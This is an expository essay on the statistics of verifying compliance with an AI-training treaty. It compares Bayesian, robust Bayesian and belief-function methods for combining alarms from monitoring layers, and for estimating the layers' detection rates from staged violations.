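Under compliance, the three-layer pattern of one alarm and two clears has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0451. If every layer detects 90% of violations, the pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 under violation, and the likelihood ratio is 0.009/0.0451 = 0.20. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 0.20 gives odds of 0.022, or a probability of violation of 2.2%.

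If every layer detects only half of violations, the probability of this pattern given a violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is then 2.77, and the probability of a violation is 23.5%. The same reports are stronger evidence of a violation when the layers are worse, because two good layers would rarely both miss one.

| Detection rate of every layer | Three-layer case | Ten-layer case |
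|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 16.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.3 | 26.6% | 0.52% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 0.018% |
| 0.7 | 13.4% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 0.000000002% |

In the ten-layer case, a higher detection rate always makes the clears more reassuring. The three-layer figure rises to 26.7% at d = 1/3 and then falls. A verifier who isn't sure whether its layers are mediocre or excellent therefore can't tell which guess is cautious without looking at the reports.

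The layers may also have different detection rates. If attestation detects 90% of violations and the other two layers each detect 50%, the probability of violation is 35.7%. If attestation detects 50% and the other two each detect 90%, it is 1.2%. Belief functions had the same difficulty when the verifier guessed the layers' reliabilities.

### Averaging over the possible values

A Bayesian who doesn't want to commit to one value of the detection rate d can put a probability distribution on it and average the likelihood over that distribution. The simplest choice is a uniform distribution, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Maskell notes that likelihoods usually come from averaging over other unknown quantities anyway.

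Suppose first that each layer has its own detection rate, and that learning one rate would tell the verifier nothing about the others. We can then average each layer's contribution separately. Under a uniform distribution, d and 1 − d both average 1/2, so under violation the three-layer pattern has probability 1/8 and the ten clears have probability 1/1,024. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of violation of 23.5% for the three-layer pattern and 0.018% for the ten clears.

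These results are identical to those for d = 0.5. Each layer's detection rate enters the product only once, so only its average, here 0.5, affects the result. A verifier who knows nothing about the ten layers, and so spreads the probability over all possible detection rates, is therefore as reassured by ten clears as one who has established that each layer catches exactly half of all violations.

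Now suppose that all the layers share one unknown detection rate, d. This would be a reasonable model if the verifier were mainly uncertain about how good the violator is at evasion, since a state that can fool the power meter may be able to fool the other instruments too. We have to average the whole product at once. The average of d × (1 − d)² over all values of d from 0 to 1 is 1/12, and the average of (1 − d)^10 is 1/11. The probability of violation is 17.0% in the three-layer case and 1.7% in the ten-layer case.

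| Uniform distribution on d | Three-layer case | Ten-layer case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rate for each layer | 23.5% | 0.018% |
| One rate shared by all layers | 17.0% | 1.7% |

Ten clear reports are about ninety times weaker as evidence of compliance when the layers share one unknown detection rate, d, than when each layer has its own. Suppose the party is cheating and the reports arrive one at a time. The first layer misses the violation with probability 1/2. If the rate is shared, that miss is evidence that d is low, so the second layer misses with probability 2/3, the third with probability 3/4, and so on up to the tenth, with probability 10/11. The probability that all ten miss is the product of these fractions, 1/11. If the rates are separate, a miss by one layer is not evidence about the others, so each layer misses with probability 1/2 and the probability that all ten miss is 1/1,024.

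In the three-layer case, sharing one detection rate has the opposite effect, lowering the probability of violation from 23.5% to 17.0%. The shared rate has to account for both the alarm and the two misses, but a high rate makes the misses unlikely and a low rate makes the alarm unlikely. With separate rates, attestation could be good at detecting violations while the other two layers are bad at it.

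If the layers share an unknown rate d, their reports are no longer independent given the truth alone. They would be independent if the verifier also knew d. This dependence is easy to overlook. Maskell's general formula treats the rates as separate, giving each measurement its own unknown parameters and multiplying the averages, and Haenni and Hartmann leave dependent sources to future work.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two versions, but even a small chance of a shared rate greatly raises the probability of violation. If the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that one rate applies to all the layers and a 90% chance that each has its own, ten clear reports leave a 0.18% probability of violation, ten times the 0.018% for separate rates. A verifier can rely on the lower figure only if it is almost certain that its layers don't share a weakness.

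The shared uniform distribution also gives strange results over long runs of clears. After 18 clears, the chance that a violator produces another is 19/20, the same as for a compliant party, so the nineteenth clear does not change the probability of violation. Each further clear raises it. The probability never falls below 1.45%, and after 88 clears in a row it is back above the prior of 10%. This is a milder form of the anomaly in the IR model, where an all-clear slightly raises the probability of violation.

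The uniform distribution causes this because it puts 5% of its weight on detection rates below the false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the distribution starts at 0.05 instead of 0, the likelihood ratio for n clears becomes exactly 1/(n + 1). Ten clears then lower the probability of violation to 1.0%, and every further clear lowers it a little more.

### A layer that either works or answers at random

The verifier can describe how a layer fails instead of putting a distribution on d. Haenni and Hartmann summarise a Bayesian model that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann discuss in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In this model, the source is reliable with probability ρ, in which case it reports the truth. Otherwise it raises an alarm with probability r, whatever the party is doing. Maskell's error probability is based on a similar idea.

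Only an unreliable layer can raise a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is f = (1 − ρ) × r. During a violation, a layer alarms either because it is reliable or by chance, so the detection rate is d = ρ + (1 − ρ) × r. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, f is the required 0.05 and d is 0.55. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.05 = 11, and a clear has one of 0.45/0.95 = 0.474. In the three-layer case, one alarm and two clears have a combined likelihood ratio of 11 × 0.474 × 0.474 = 2.47, which gives a 21.5% probability of violation. Ten clears give a probability of 0.006%.

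The detection rate in this model always equals ρ + f, so it can't be lower than the false-alarm rate. But the verifier still has to guess ρ and r, because data from compliant sites determine only the product (1 − ρ) × r, and many pairs of values fit.

| ρ | r | f | d | Three-layer case | Ten-layer case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 25.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 21.5% | 0.006% |
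| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.6% | practically 0 |

The model has the advantage of also updating the verifier's probability that each layer was working. With ρ = 0.5, the three reports lower this probability from 0.50 to 0.20 for attestation, but only to 0.41 for power monitoring and for inspection. Technicians should therefore check the attestation system first.

The model is less suitable for permanent faults. In the model, a reliable layer never raises a false alarm, so if a layer's reliability were fixed, one false alarm at a compliant site would prove the layer worthless. The model therefore fits the worked cases only if a layer can be reliable in one period and unreliable in the next, like a sensor that occasionally loses its calibration.

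### Reporting the whole range

Robust Bayesian analysis avoids choosing among these assumptions by applying Bayes' rule to every admissible detection rate. Suppose each layer's rate can be anything from 0 to 1. The three layers' reports point most strongly to a violation if attestation catches every violation and the other two layers catch none. A violator would then always produce this pattern. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.0451 = 22.2, which gives odds of 2.46 to 1 and a 71.1% probability of violation.

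At the other extreme, if power monitoring catches every violation, its clear report means there was none, so the range is 0 to 71.1%. For the ten clear reports, the worst case is that all ten layers never alarm during a violation. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.599 = 1.67, and the range is 0 to 15.7%.

*Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) gives the general rule for two hypotheses. The highest posterior odds are the highest prior odds times the highest likelihood ratio, and the lowest are the product of the two lowest values. Walley interprets such ranges as limits on the bets a person would accept. A verifier with a range of 0 to 71.1% would not bet on a violation at any price, and would bet against one only if the price implied a probability above 71.1%. At prices between these limits, the evidence doesn't settle which side to take. Walley objects to reading the range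 as bounds on an undiscovered true probability, because in most problems no such probability exists.

The three-layer range again depends on whether the layers share one unknown rate. If they do, its upper end falls from 71.1% to 26.7%, the peak found earlier at d = 1/3. The ten-layer range remains 0 to 15.7% because its worst case already gives every layer the same rate, 0.

#### Reports that leave the verifier less certain

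Robust analysis can be disconcerting even with a single layer, because the verifier may know in advance that either report will replace a precise probability with a range that extends above and below it. For example, the probability of violation is exactly 10% before the layer reports. If the layer alarms, the range is 0 to 69.0%. If it reports clear, the range is 0 to 10.5%.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this dilation. Their simplest example is a pair of coin flips, each fair by itself, whose relationship is unknown. Before we see the first flip, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly 1/2. After we see it, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because the second flip might always match the first or always differ from it.

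Dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention two researchers who encountered dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. For a treaty, that would mean not installing the monitoring layer.

The problem looks less mysterious if we follow individual detection rates.

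| Assumed detection rate | Probability of violation after an alarm | After a clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.5% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 0% |

No row of the table shows dilation. In the first row, a clear result is incriminating and an alarm proves innocence, while in the last two rows the reverse is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probabilities to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. Here the members all start at 10%, but they disagree from the start about what an alarm would mean.

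In a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis agreed that conditioning on the report reveals existing indeterminacy rather than creating it. Goutis advised robust Bayesians not to worry about dilation for now, but not to dismiss it as unimportant.

#### Restoring the direction of the evidence

Wasserman and Seidenfeld also show, for a simple case, that dilation disappears when the direction of dependence between two events is known. The monotone-alarm assumption settles that direction for a monitoring layer by requiring d to be at least f. This removes only the detection rates below 0.05, which were the ones at which an alarm lowered the probability of violation and a clear raised it. That probability now ranges from 10% to 69.0% after an alarm and from 0 to 10% after a clear.

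In the worked cases, the ranges become 0 to 69.0% for three layers and 0 to 10% for ten clears. The 10% is the prior, since the layers might alarm no more often for a violator than for an honest party. Belief functions gave a similar answer under the same assumption because they treated every clear as vacuous.

A verifier with reason to assume a higher minimum detection rate can narrow the ranges further. The lower end remains 0 in both cases, because the layers that reported clear might still have a detection rate of 1.

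| Minimum detection rate of every layer | Upper end, three-layer case | Upper end, ten-layer case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.1% | 15.7% |
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 54.7% | 0.52% |
| 0.5 | 38.1% | 0.018% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.000000002% |

Assuming even a modest minimum detection rate makes ten clear reports very reassuring, but it has much less effect on how to interpret a single alarm. In the three-layer case, attestation could still have caught a violation that the other layers missed.

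### Where belief functions and Bayesian ranges meet

Dempster's rule can also produce the upper ends of the first two ranges, 71.1% and 15.7%, if a prior is added. Without a prior, the IR model, which assumes nothing about a layer's behaviour during a violation, gave beliefs in violation of 0.955 and 0.40. Haenni and Hartmann show how to add the prior as one more mass function, here with 0.10 on {V}, 0.90 on {C} and nothing on {V, C}.

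With no mass left on {V, C}, the result is a single number. Under IR, every report is fully compatible with violation, while its compatibility with compliance equals its probability under compliance. Haenni and Hartmann's formula then gives

three-layer case: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0451) = 71.1%

ten-layer case: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.599) = 15.7%

To see why these match the upper ends of the robust ranges, let L be the unknown probability of the three reports given a violation. The joint probability of a violation and these reports is 0.10 × L. Compliance contributes 0.90 × 0.0451 ≈ 0.0406, so the total probability of the reports is 0.10 × L + 0.0406.

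*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares how the two methods handle such a fraction. The generalised Bayes rule, used for updating in robust analysis, finds the largest value of the whole fraction. Dempster's rule finds the largest numerator and the largest denominator separately, then divides the first by the second. The results generally differ, but here the numerator, the denominator and the fraction are all largest when L = 1, so both methods give 0.10/0.1406 = 71.1%.

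The two rules give different lower bounds. The generalised Bayes rule finds the smallest value of the fraction, which is 0 when L = 0. Dempster's rule calculates the largest value for compliance, 0.0406/0.1406 = 28.9%, and subtracts it from 1, which gives 71.1% again. It keeps the denominator at its maximum, so it leaves out the possibility that a violator couldn't have produced these reports.

So with this prior, the belief-function result is the Bayesian answer for the detection rates least favourable to the party. This is still true when we add the monotone-alarm assumption, under which Dempster's rule gives 69.0% and 10%. A reader who saw only "71.1%" would probably take it for a best estimate, although it is the top of a range that starts at 0.

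The least favourable rates also change with the report. After an alarm from a single layer, the IR model with a prior gives the probability for d = 1, 69.0%. After a clear, it gives the probability for d = 0, 10.5%. Both are above the verifier's 10% prior. This is impossible under ordinary probability, because the prior is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible report.

Gong and Meng call such results "sure loss", a term from betting. A verifier who treated these numbers as fair prices would sell a bet on violation for 10 cents before the report, then buy it back for 10.5 or 69 cents afterward, losing money either way. The monotone-alarm assumption lowers the figure after a clear report to 10%, but one report still raises the probability and neither lowers it, so these numbers are safe to use only as upper limits.

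The two frameworks differ more without a prior. If the prior probability of violation could be anything from 0 to 1, robust analysis leaves that range unchanged after any reports that have positive probability under both hypotheses. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article calls this belief inertia. Gong and Meng show that the generalised Bayes rule can't update without prior information, however strong the data are. Dempster's rule can update without it, which is how the IR model produced a belief of 0.955 in the three-layer case.

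### Is a uniform distribution neutral?

The 0.018% for ten clears came from a uniform distribution on d. This isn't a neutral way to express ignorance, because the result depends on which quantity we give the uniform distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Jake Chandler that uses a quantity and its inverse, such as how fast ice falls through a cloud and how long it stays there. A uniform distribution on one implies a non-uniform distribution on the other, although both describe the same fact. Maskell defends Bayesian methods but accepts this point, and notes that one can't be ignorant about every way of describing a variable at once.

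The choice of prior for the detection rates matters a great deal for the ten clears. Suppose that each layer reports weekly and a violation lasts four weeks. One analyst treats every weekly detection rate as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. Another treats every probability of catching the violation at some point in those four weeks as equally likely. If a layer's misses are independent from week to week, the second choice implies an average weekly detection rate of only 0.2. With separate rates, ten clears in one week then leave a 2.0% probability of violation, more than a hundred times the first analyst's 0.018%. The three-layer figure changes little, from 23.5% to 24.0%.

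Maskell defends the use of a Bayesian prior because it at least makes the assumptions explicit. An analyst who leaves the prior out may bring in a strong one by accident. In the IR calculation, for instance, the 71.1% depends on unstated detection rates of 1 and 0. An explicit uniform distribution is easier to criticise, and both analysts in the example could see exactly where they disagreed.

Other Bayesians reply that a precise probability can distinguish ignorance from knowledge by how it changes with new evidence. Suppose one verifier has a uniform distribution on d and another knows that d = 0.5. Both give a 50% chance that a violation would set off an alarm. If they learned that the layer had missed three real violations, the first would lower this to 20% and the second would stay at 50%. This difference doesn't help a verifier who must judge the party before such evidence exists, because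 both would give the same verdict today.

Walley rejects the requirement to give a precise probability. If someone hands us an urn of coloured balls and says nothing about the colours, we have no basis for a precise probability that the first ball drawn will be red. Much the same is true of an untested layer's detection rate, although the engineers who built the layer usually know something about it.

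### Are the ranges too wide to use?

A range of 0 to 71.1% allows almost any conclusion, and critics of imprecise probabilities often complain about such results. Walley replies that wide ranges come from weak assumptions, not from a faulty method. A method that returned a narrower range from the same assumptions would add information that nobody had supplied and that might contradict what the experts believe.

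Walley borrows an example from other critics, restated here in terms of sites. If every type A site is also type B, and 99.9% of type B sites have some property, we can't conclude that most type A sites have it, because type A sites may be few and may all belong to the exceptional 0.1%. But if an expert judges, without giving a number, that type A sites are no less likely to have the property than other type B sites, then the probability that a type A site has it is at least 99.9%.

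The monotone-alarm assumption is a judgement of this kind, and it made the range shift in opposite directions after an alarm and after a clear result. It has less effect in the three-layer case, where the upper end falls only from 71.1% to 69.0%. Walley's reply explains why that range is wide but doesn't give the verifier a narrower one.

The upper ends are useful even when the full range is not. Under the monotone-alarm assumption and a prior of 10%, ten clears cannot justify putting the probability of violation above 10%. Treating them as proof of innocence would require first defending a minimum detection rate.

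### Whose prior on violation?

All of these answers still use a prior of 0.10, which the parties may dispute more strongly than any detection rate. Coolen (2020), in *A Note on Bayesian Decision Theory with Imprecise Prior Probabilities*, objects that a single prior doesn't show how much information it is based on and causes problems when experts' opinions have to be combined. Coolen proposes a range of priors instead.

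Suppose the monitored party accepts a prior of 1% and its rival insists on 30%. With separate uniform distributions on the detection rates, the three-layer reports give the party a probability of violation of 2.7% and the rival one of 54%. Both multiply their prior odds by the same likelihood ratio of 2.77, so their posterior odds still differ by a factor of 42. If we use the whole range of priors and the monotone-alarm assumption, Walley's rule gives a range of 0 to 89.6%.

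Bayesians often reply that such differences disappear as evidence accumulates. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen describe this as a defence against the charge that Bayesian methods are too subjective. They also repeat an observation by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues that the short run is often of greater interest.

Even many clear reports from untested layers may not lower the upper end of each party's range of probabilities for a violation. If the parties agree on a separate uniform distribution for each layer's detection rate, d, ten clear reports bring both of their probabilities below 0.1%. But if they agree only that d is at least the false-alarm rate, f, the upper ends stay at 1% and 30% however many clear reports there are, because the layers may be unable to tell a violator from an honest party. If they could also agree that every layer's detection rate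 is at least 0.3, ten clear reports would bring even the rival's upper end below 2%.

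## Estimating a detection rate from staged violations

The ranges in the previous section are wide because compliant sites provide no evidence about the detection rate, d. Inspectors can gather some by staging violations. With the operator's agreement, they run forbidden training on a cluster that the layer monitors, without telling the layer's analysts when, and count how often the layer raises an alarm. If every layer in the three-layer case detected ten staged violations out of ten, a Bayesian who started from separate uniform distributions would lower the probability of violation from 23.5% to 1.5%. That figure assumes that real violations are as easy to detect as staged ones, which no number of staged trials can test.

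### Three estimates from the same trials

Suppose a layer detects r of n staged violations and the trials are independent. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) that it will detect the next one. This is the Bayesian result for a verifier who starts with a uniform prior on d. After ten detections in ten trials, the probability is 11/12, or about 0.917.

Dempster (1966), in *New Methods for Reasoning Towards Posterior Distributions Based on Sample Data*, derived upper and lower probabilities from such counts without using a prior. Martin, Zhang and Liu (2010), in *Dempster-Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs*, explain the construction. Each trial has a random number u between 0 and 1, and the layer detects the violation if u is no larger than the detection rate d. So d is at least u if the layer detects the violation, and below u if it misses.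 We never see these numbers, but after r detections in n trials, d must lie between the r-th smallest and the next one up. On average, n random numbers divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal pieces, so the expected bounds on d are r/(n + 1) and (r + 1)/(n + 1). Ten detections in ten trials give expected bounds of 0.909 and 1.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model applies Bayes' rule to a set of priors, each of which has the same effect as adding s imaginary trials to the real ones. With r detections in n real trials, the estimate ranges from r/(n + s), if all the imaginary trials are misses, to (r + s)/(n + s), if they are all detections. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested an s between 1 and 2. With s = 2, ten detections in ten trials give a range of 0.833 to 1.

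| Detections / trials | Laplace | Dempster, expected bounds | Walley, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 / 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.333 to 1 |
| 8 / 10 | 0.75 | 0.727 to 0.818 | 0.667 to 0.833 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.917 | 0.909 to 1 | 0.833 to 1 |
| 59 / 59 | 0.984 | 0.983 to 1 | 0.967 to 1 |

The three methods differ most before any trials, when Laplace's rule gives one half and the other two give the vacuous range from 0 to 1. They are still closely related. Walley's bounds with s = 1 are identical to Dempster's expected bounds. Laplace's estimate is always the midpoint of Walley's range with s = 2, because its uniform prior is equivalent to one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss.

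The choice of s still matters for a perfect record. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that Walley's model with s = 2 learns too fast when some kind of event has never occurred. Ten detections without a miss are such a case. Setting s to 4 would lower the bottom of the range from 0.833 to 0.714.

### Why 0.95 takes 59 trials

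A treaty might require a minimum detection rate at a stated level of confidence. Classical statistics sets this minimum by asking how bad a layer could be and still have a reasonable chance of passing every trial. A layer with detection rate d passes n independent trials with probability d^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% lower bound:

d = 0.05^(1/n)

If a layer catches all ten staged violations, the lower bound on its detection rate is 0.74, because a layer that catches only 74% would still catch ten in a row about one time in twenty. Raising the bound to 0.95 takes 59 straight detections, since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. If the layer misses once, it takes 93 trials. A bound of 0.99 would take 299 trials without a miss.

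The other methods give nearly the same bound. In Dempster's construction, the belief that d is at least q after n straight detections is 1 − q^n, so a belief of 0.95 gives the same bound of 0.74. A uniform prior gives 0.76 and needs 58 straight detections to raise the bound to 0.95. Martin and colleagues warn that Dempster's beliefs don't in general guarantee long-run error rates, but they can still perform well. In *Estimating limits from Poisson counting data using Dempster-Shafer analysis*, Edlefsen, Liu and Dempster (2009) report a simulated particle-physics contest in which their 90% and 99% limits mostly held about as often as they should, or somewhat more often.

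Kimpson's power monitor detected all 188 staged bursts of training. If the bursts counted as independent trials, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 0.984. But they all took place on one chip, so a fault in that setup could have affected every result.

### Ten trials per layer in the three-layer case

Suppose that each of the three layers has detected all ten staged violations, and that real violators are no harder to detect. The Laplace estimate for each layer is 11/12, so a violation would produce one alarm and two clears with probability 11/12 × 1/12 × 1/12 = 0.0064. A compliant party would produce the same result with probability 0.0451. With the prior of 0.10, the probability of violation given this result is 1.5%.

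Which layers were tested matters as much as the results. If only attestation had been tested, and the verifier still had uniform distributions for the other two layers, the probability of violation would rise to 36%, because the alarm would come from the one layer known to work on staged violations.

With robust ranges and belief functions, the verifier can use the trials to set a minimum detection rate. In contextual discounting, this minimum becomes β_V, the reliability during a violation. Dempster's construction supports that step. After ten detections, a clear report is compatible with a violation only if the next random number exceeds all ten earlier ones, which has probability 1/11.

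| Source of the minimum | Minimum d | Belief in violation, no prior | Plausibility, no prior | Bayesian range, prior 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | none beyond d ≥ f | 0.95 | 1 | 0 to 69.0% |
| Classical 95% bound | 0.741 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0 to 14.2% |
| Walley, s = 2 | 0.833 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0 to 6.4% |
| Dempster, or Walley with s = 1 | 0.909 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 to 2.0% |

Thirty trials have narrowed every answer a great deal. The belief in violation nevertheless varies from 0.14 to 0.56 depending on how the verifier summarises the same perfect record. Under the classical bound, the Bayesian range still reaches above the prior, so a cautious verifier couldn't rule out that the three reports had made a violation more likely. (That bound holds with 95% confidence for each layer separately, and with only about 90% for the two clears together.)

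The frameworks now differ mostly because of the prior. If the verifier adds the prior of 0.10 to the belief-function calculation in the last row, the result is 1.8%, close to the Bayesian upper end of 2.0%.

### A violator who chooses the method

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) study a similar problem in nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. The usual calculation requires the mix of test cases to match the mix the system will meet in operation. In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which cover a rare kind of incident. If that kind made up 10.2% of real incidents instead of 0.2%, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would rise from 0.1% to 4%.

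Unlike a reactor fault, a state that plans to violate a treaty can study the monitoring system first, and it will use whichever method the layer detects worst. Suppose that inspectors stage 59 violations and the layer detects all of them, but only three used the method that the state later chooses. Then only those three trials count, and the lower bound on the detection rate is 0.05^(1/3), or 0.37, instead of 0.95. If no trial used that method, the bound is 0.

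Testing more methods helps but takes more trials. Establishing a minimum detection rate of 0.95 for each of six known methods would take 6 × 59 = 354 straight detections.

Chen, Dale and colleagues make the same distinction for nuclear arms control in *Developing a System Evaluation Methodology for a Warhead Monitoring System*. They think statistical methods may be enough for honest mistakes, which occur more or less at random. But they argue that measuring performance against a cheating party requires game theory, because a cheater would know the limits of the inspections and plan around them. Their paper includes made-up figures for an instrument that has to tell warheads from three other objects. After a two-hour measurement, the instrument rejects the three objects with probabilities of 85%, 21% and 96%. Inspectors who staged each substitution equally often would find an average detection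 rate of 67%, but a cheater who knew the figures would always use the second object and be detected 21% of the time.

Staged trials are better at setting an upper limit on a layer's detection rate than a lower one. If a staged method often escapes detection, a real violator can copy it, which limits how high the detection rate can be against any violator who knows of it. Even if the layer detects every staged method, the trials set no lower limit on its detection rate against methods that nobody thought to stage.

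### Putting a number on the gap

A Bayesian can express this doubt as a prior on how much d drops between staged and real violations. Suppose the verifier assigns probability q to a real violator being able to defeat every layer, so that each layer alarms no more often than at a compliant site, and probability 1 − q to the layers performing as they did in the trials. If every layer detected ten out of ten staged violations, the results are as follows.

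| q | Three-layer case | Ten-layer case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 5.3% |

In the ten-layer case, almost all the remaining probability comes from q. A thousand successful trials per layer would leave the last three entries in that column unchanged. The probability of the staged record depends on the detection rate for staged violations but not on the drop, so the trials don't change the verifier's opinion about the drop unless it has some prior reason to connect the drop to that rate. The record from compliant sites had the same limitation with d itself.

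With belief functions, the verifier discounts the trial results. A discount rate of 0.3 assigns weight 0.7 to the results applying to real violators and weight 0.3 to their being irrelevant. If one discount covers all the layers, ten clears leave violation with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3, again regardless of the number of trials. Combining this with a prior of 0.10 gives a 3.2% probability of violation, the same as the Bayesian answer for q = 0.3.

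The two methods give different answers in the three-layer case. The discount of 0.3 raises the belief in violation from 0.14 to 0.85, or to 40% when we add the prior, while the Bayesian answer is only 4.2%. The discount doesn't specify how the layers behave when the trial results don't apply, so it allows for a party that has defeated power monitoring and inspection but not attestation, which would produce exactly these reports. The Bayesian prior excluded that possibility because it assumed that a capable violator defeats every layer. If the verifier assigns the 0.3 to a violator who defeats only those two layers, the Bayesian answer is 38%. The verifier therefore has to state which layers might fail together as well as how likely they are to fail.

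### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a reliability engineering method for cases in which experts can defend only one or two beliefs about a failure rate. It considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, updates each on the test results and reports the least favourable answer. It resembles robust Bayesian analysis, but Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that robust analysis measures how far the answers spread, while the conservative method is used to check whether the worst of them is still acceptable.

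Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, start from the single belief that the failure probability is at most y, held with confidence 1 − x. Before any tests, the worst case assigns probability 1 − x to a failure probability of exactly y and probability x to certain failure. The overall probability of failure is then x + y − xy.

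For a monitoring layer, a failure is a missed violation. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a layer misses at most 10% of staged violations. The worst-case probability of a miss is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, so the verifier can rely on a detection probability of 0.81. After ten straight detections, this rises to 0.897. It can never exceed 0.9, because the engineers expressed no belief that the miss rate is below 10%. If they had started with only 50% confidence, the detection probability would be 0.45 before the trials and 0.876 after them, so even a short series can offset much of the initial doubt.

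Salako and Muhammad show that if the experts have stated only one such belief, a single observed failure reduces the guaranteed probability of success to 0, no matter how many successes are also observed. In the worst case, all of the engineers' 90% confidence was that the layer never misses, which one miss disproves. Engineers can avoid this by also stating how likely they think a near-perfect layer is.

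The method also requires many tests. In one comparison, Salako and Muhammad replace a uniform prior with only the probabilities it gives to three intervals. The number of failure-free tests needed to support the same claim rises from 4,602 to between 39,000 and 47,000.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend the method to a change of setting. A self-driving car has a perfect record in City A, and its maker is fairly confident that City B is no more dangerous. Staged violations correspond to City A and real ones to City B, except that the verifier has no record of how the layer performs on real violations. Suppose the verifier is 90% confident that the layer misses at most 5% of staged violations, and 95% confident that real violations are no harder to detect. Their formula gives these guaranteed levels of confidence that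 the layer misses at most 10% of real violations.

| Straight detections of staged violations | Guaranteed confidence about real violations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.77 |
| 59 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.09 |

Beyond the first few trials, further successes reduce the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". The worst-case prior assigns the 5% doubt to the possibility that the layer never misses a staged violation but often misses real ones, perhaps because inspectors stage only easy violations. A long perfect record is more likely in that case than if the layer misses 5% of staged violations.

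The result means that the engineers' two stated beliefs are too weak to exclude the unfavourable explanation. It doesn't require them to believe that a hundredth success makes a layer worse, which few would. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add a direct belief that the failure rate in the new setting is probably low as well. In their example, a car's 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter then count for about 120 in summer. Weather and traffic statistics support their belief that summer is no worse, but a verifier has no comparable statistics about states that violate AI treaties.

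### What outside testing has found

Successes against known methods are weak evidence about untried ones, so the most useful trials come from testers who are free to invent their own methods. In two cases described earlier, an unfamiliar disguise often fooled the power-based classifier, and a graduate student broke the certified Intel module. These cases show how much a layer's reputation can depend on who has tried to defeat it. Neither provides a detection rate for a treaty, but both are reasons to set q well above zero for technical layers that only their designers have tested.

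Despite its long history, arms control offers few usable numbers. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework*, review decades of joint projects that produced proposals and testbed demonstrations of radiation detectors, tags, seals and other equipment. They find no agreed measures of performance, and no equivalent of "miles per gallon", for comparing one approach with another. A verifier that wanted a count of detections and trials for one of these devices, broken down by method of cheating, would probably have to run the trials itself.

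## What treaty monitoring projects and side-by-side comparisons have shown

Researchers have proposed belief functions for nuclear verification since the 1990s, usually because they lacked the data for a full Bayesian calculation. We know of no published test of these proposals against known violations. In other fields, researchers have run both methods on the same task, and Bayes' rule has usually performed slightly better. But most of those tasks used sensors with known or assumed error rates, and the two methods often started from different information.

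### A prototype for the nuclear test ban

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from a 1963 dispute over inspections under a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismic stations detect earthquakes and mining blasts as well as nuclear tests, and analysts have to decide which signals might come from a test.

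A prototype built for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000 uses Dempster's rule to combine monitoring evidence. *Probabilistic Integration of Seismic, Hydroacoustic and Infrasonic Data Using the Dempster-Shafer Rules*, by Der, McGarvey and Shumway, describes nine measurements, or discriminants. Six are features of the seismic signal, and the others are the event's location and any detection by underwater or low-frequency sound sensors. The prototype sorts events into five types: a single explosion on land, an underwater explosion, a mining explosion with several charges, a mine burst and an earthquake. Few measurements can separate all five, so many of them assign mass to groups of types.

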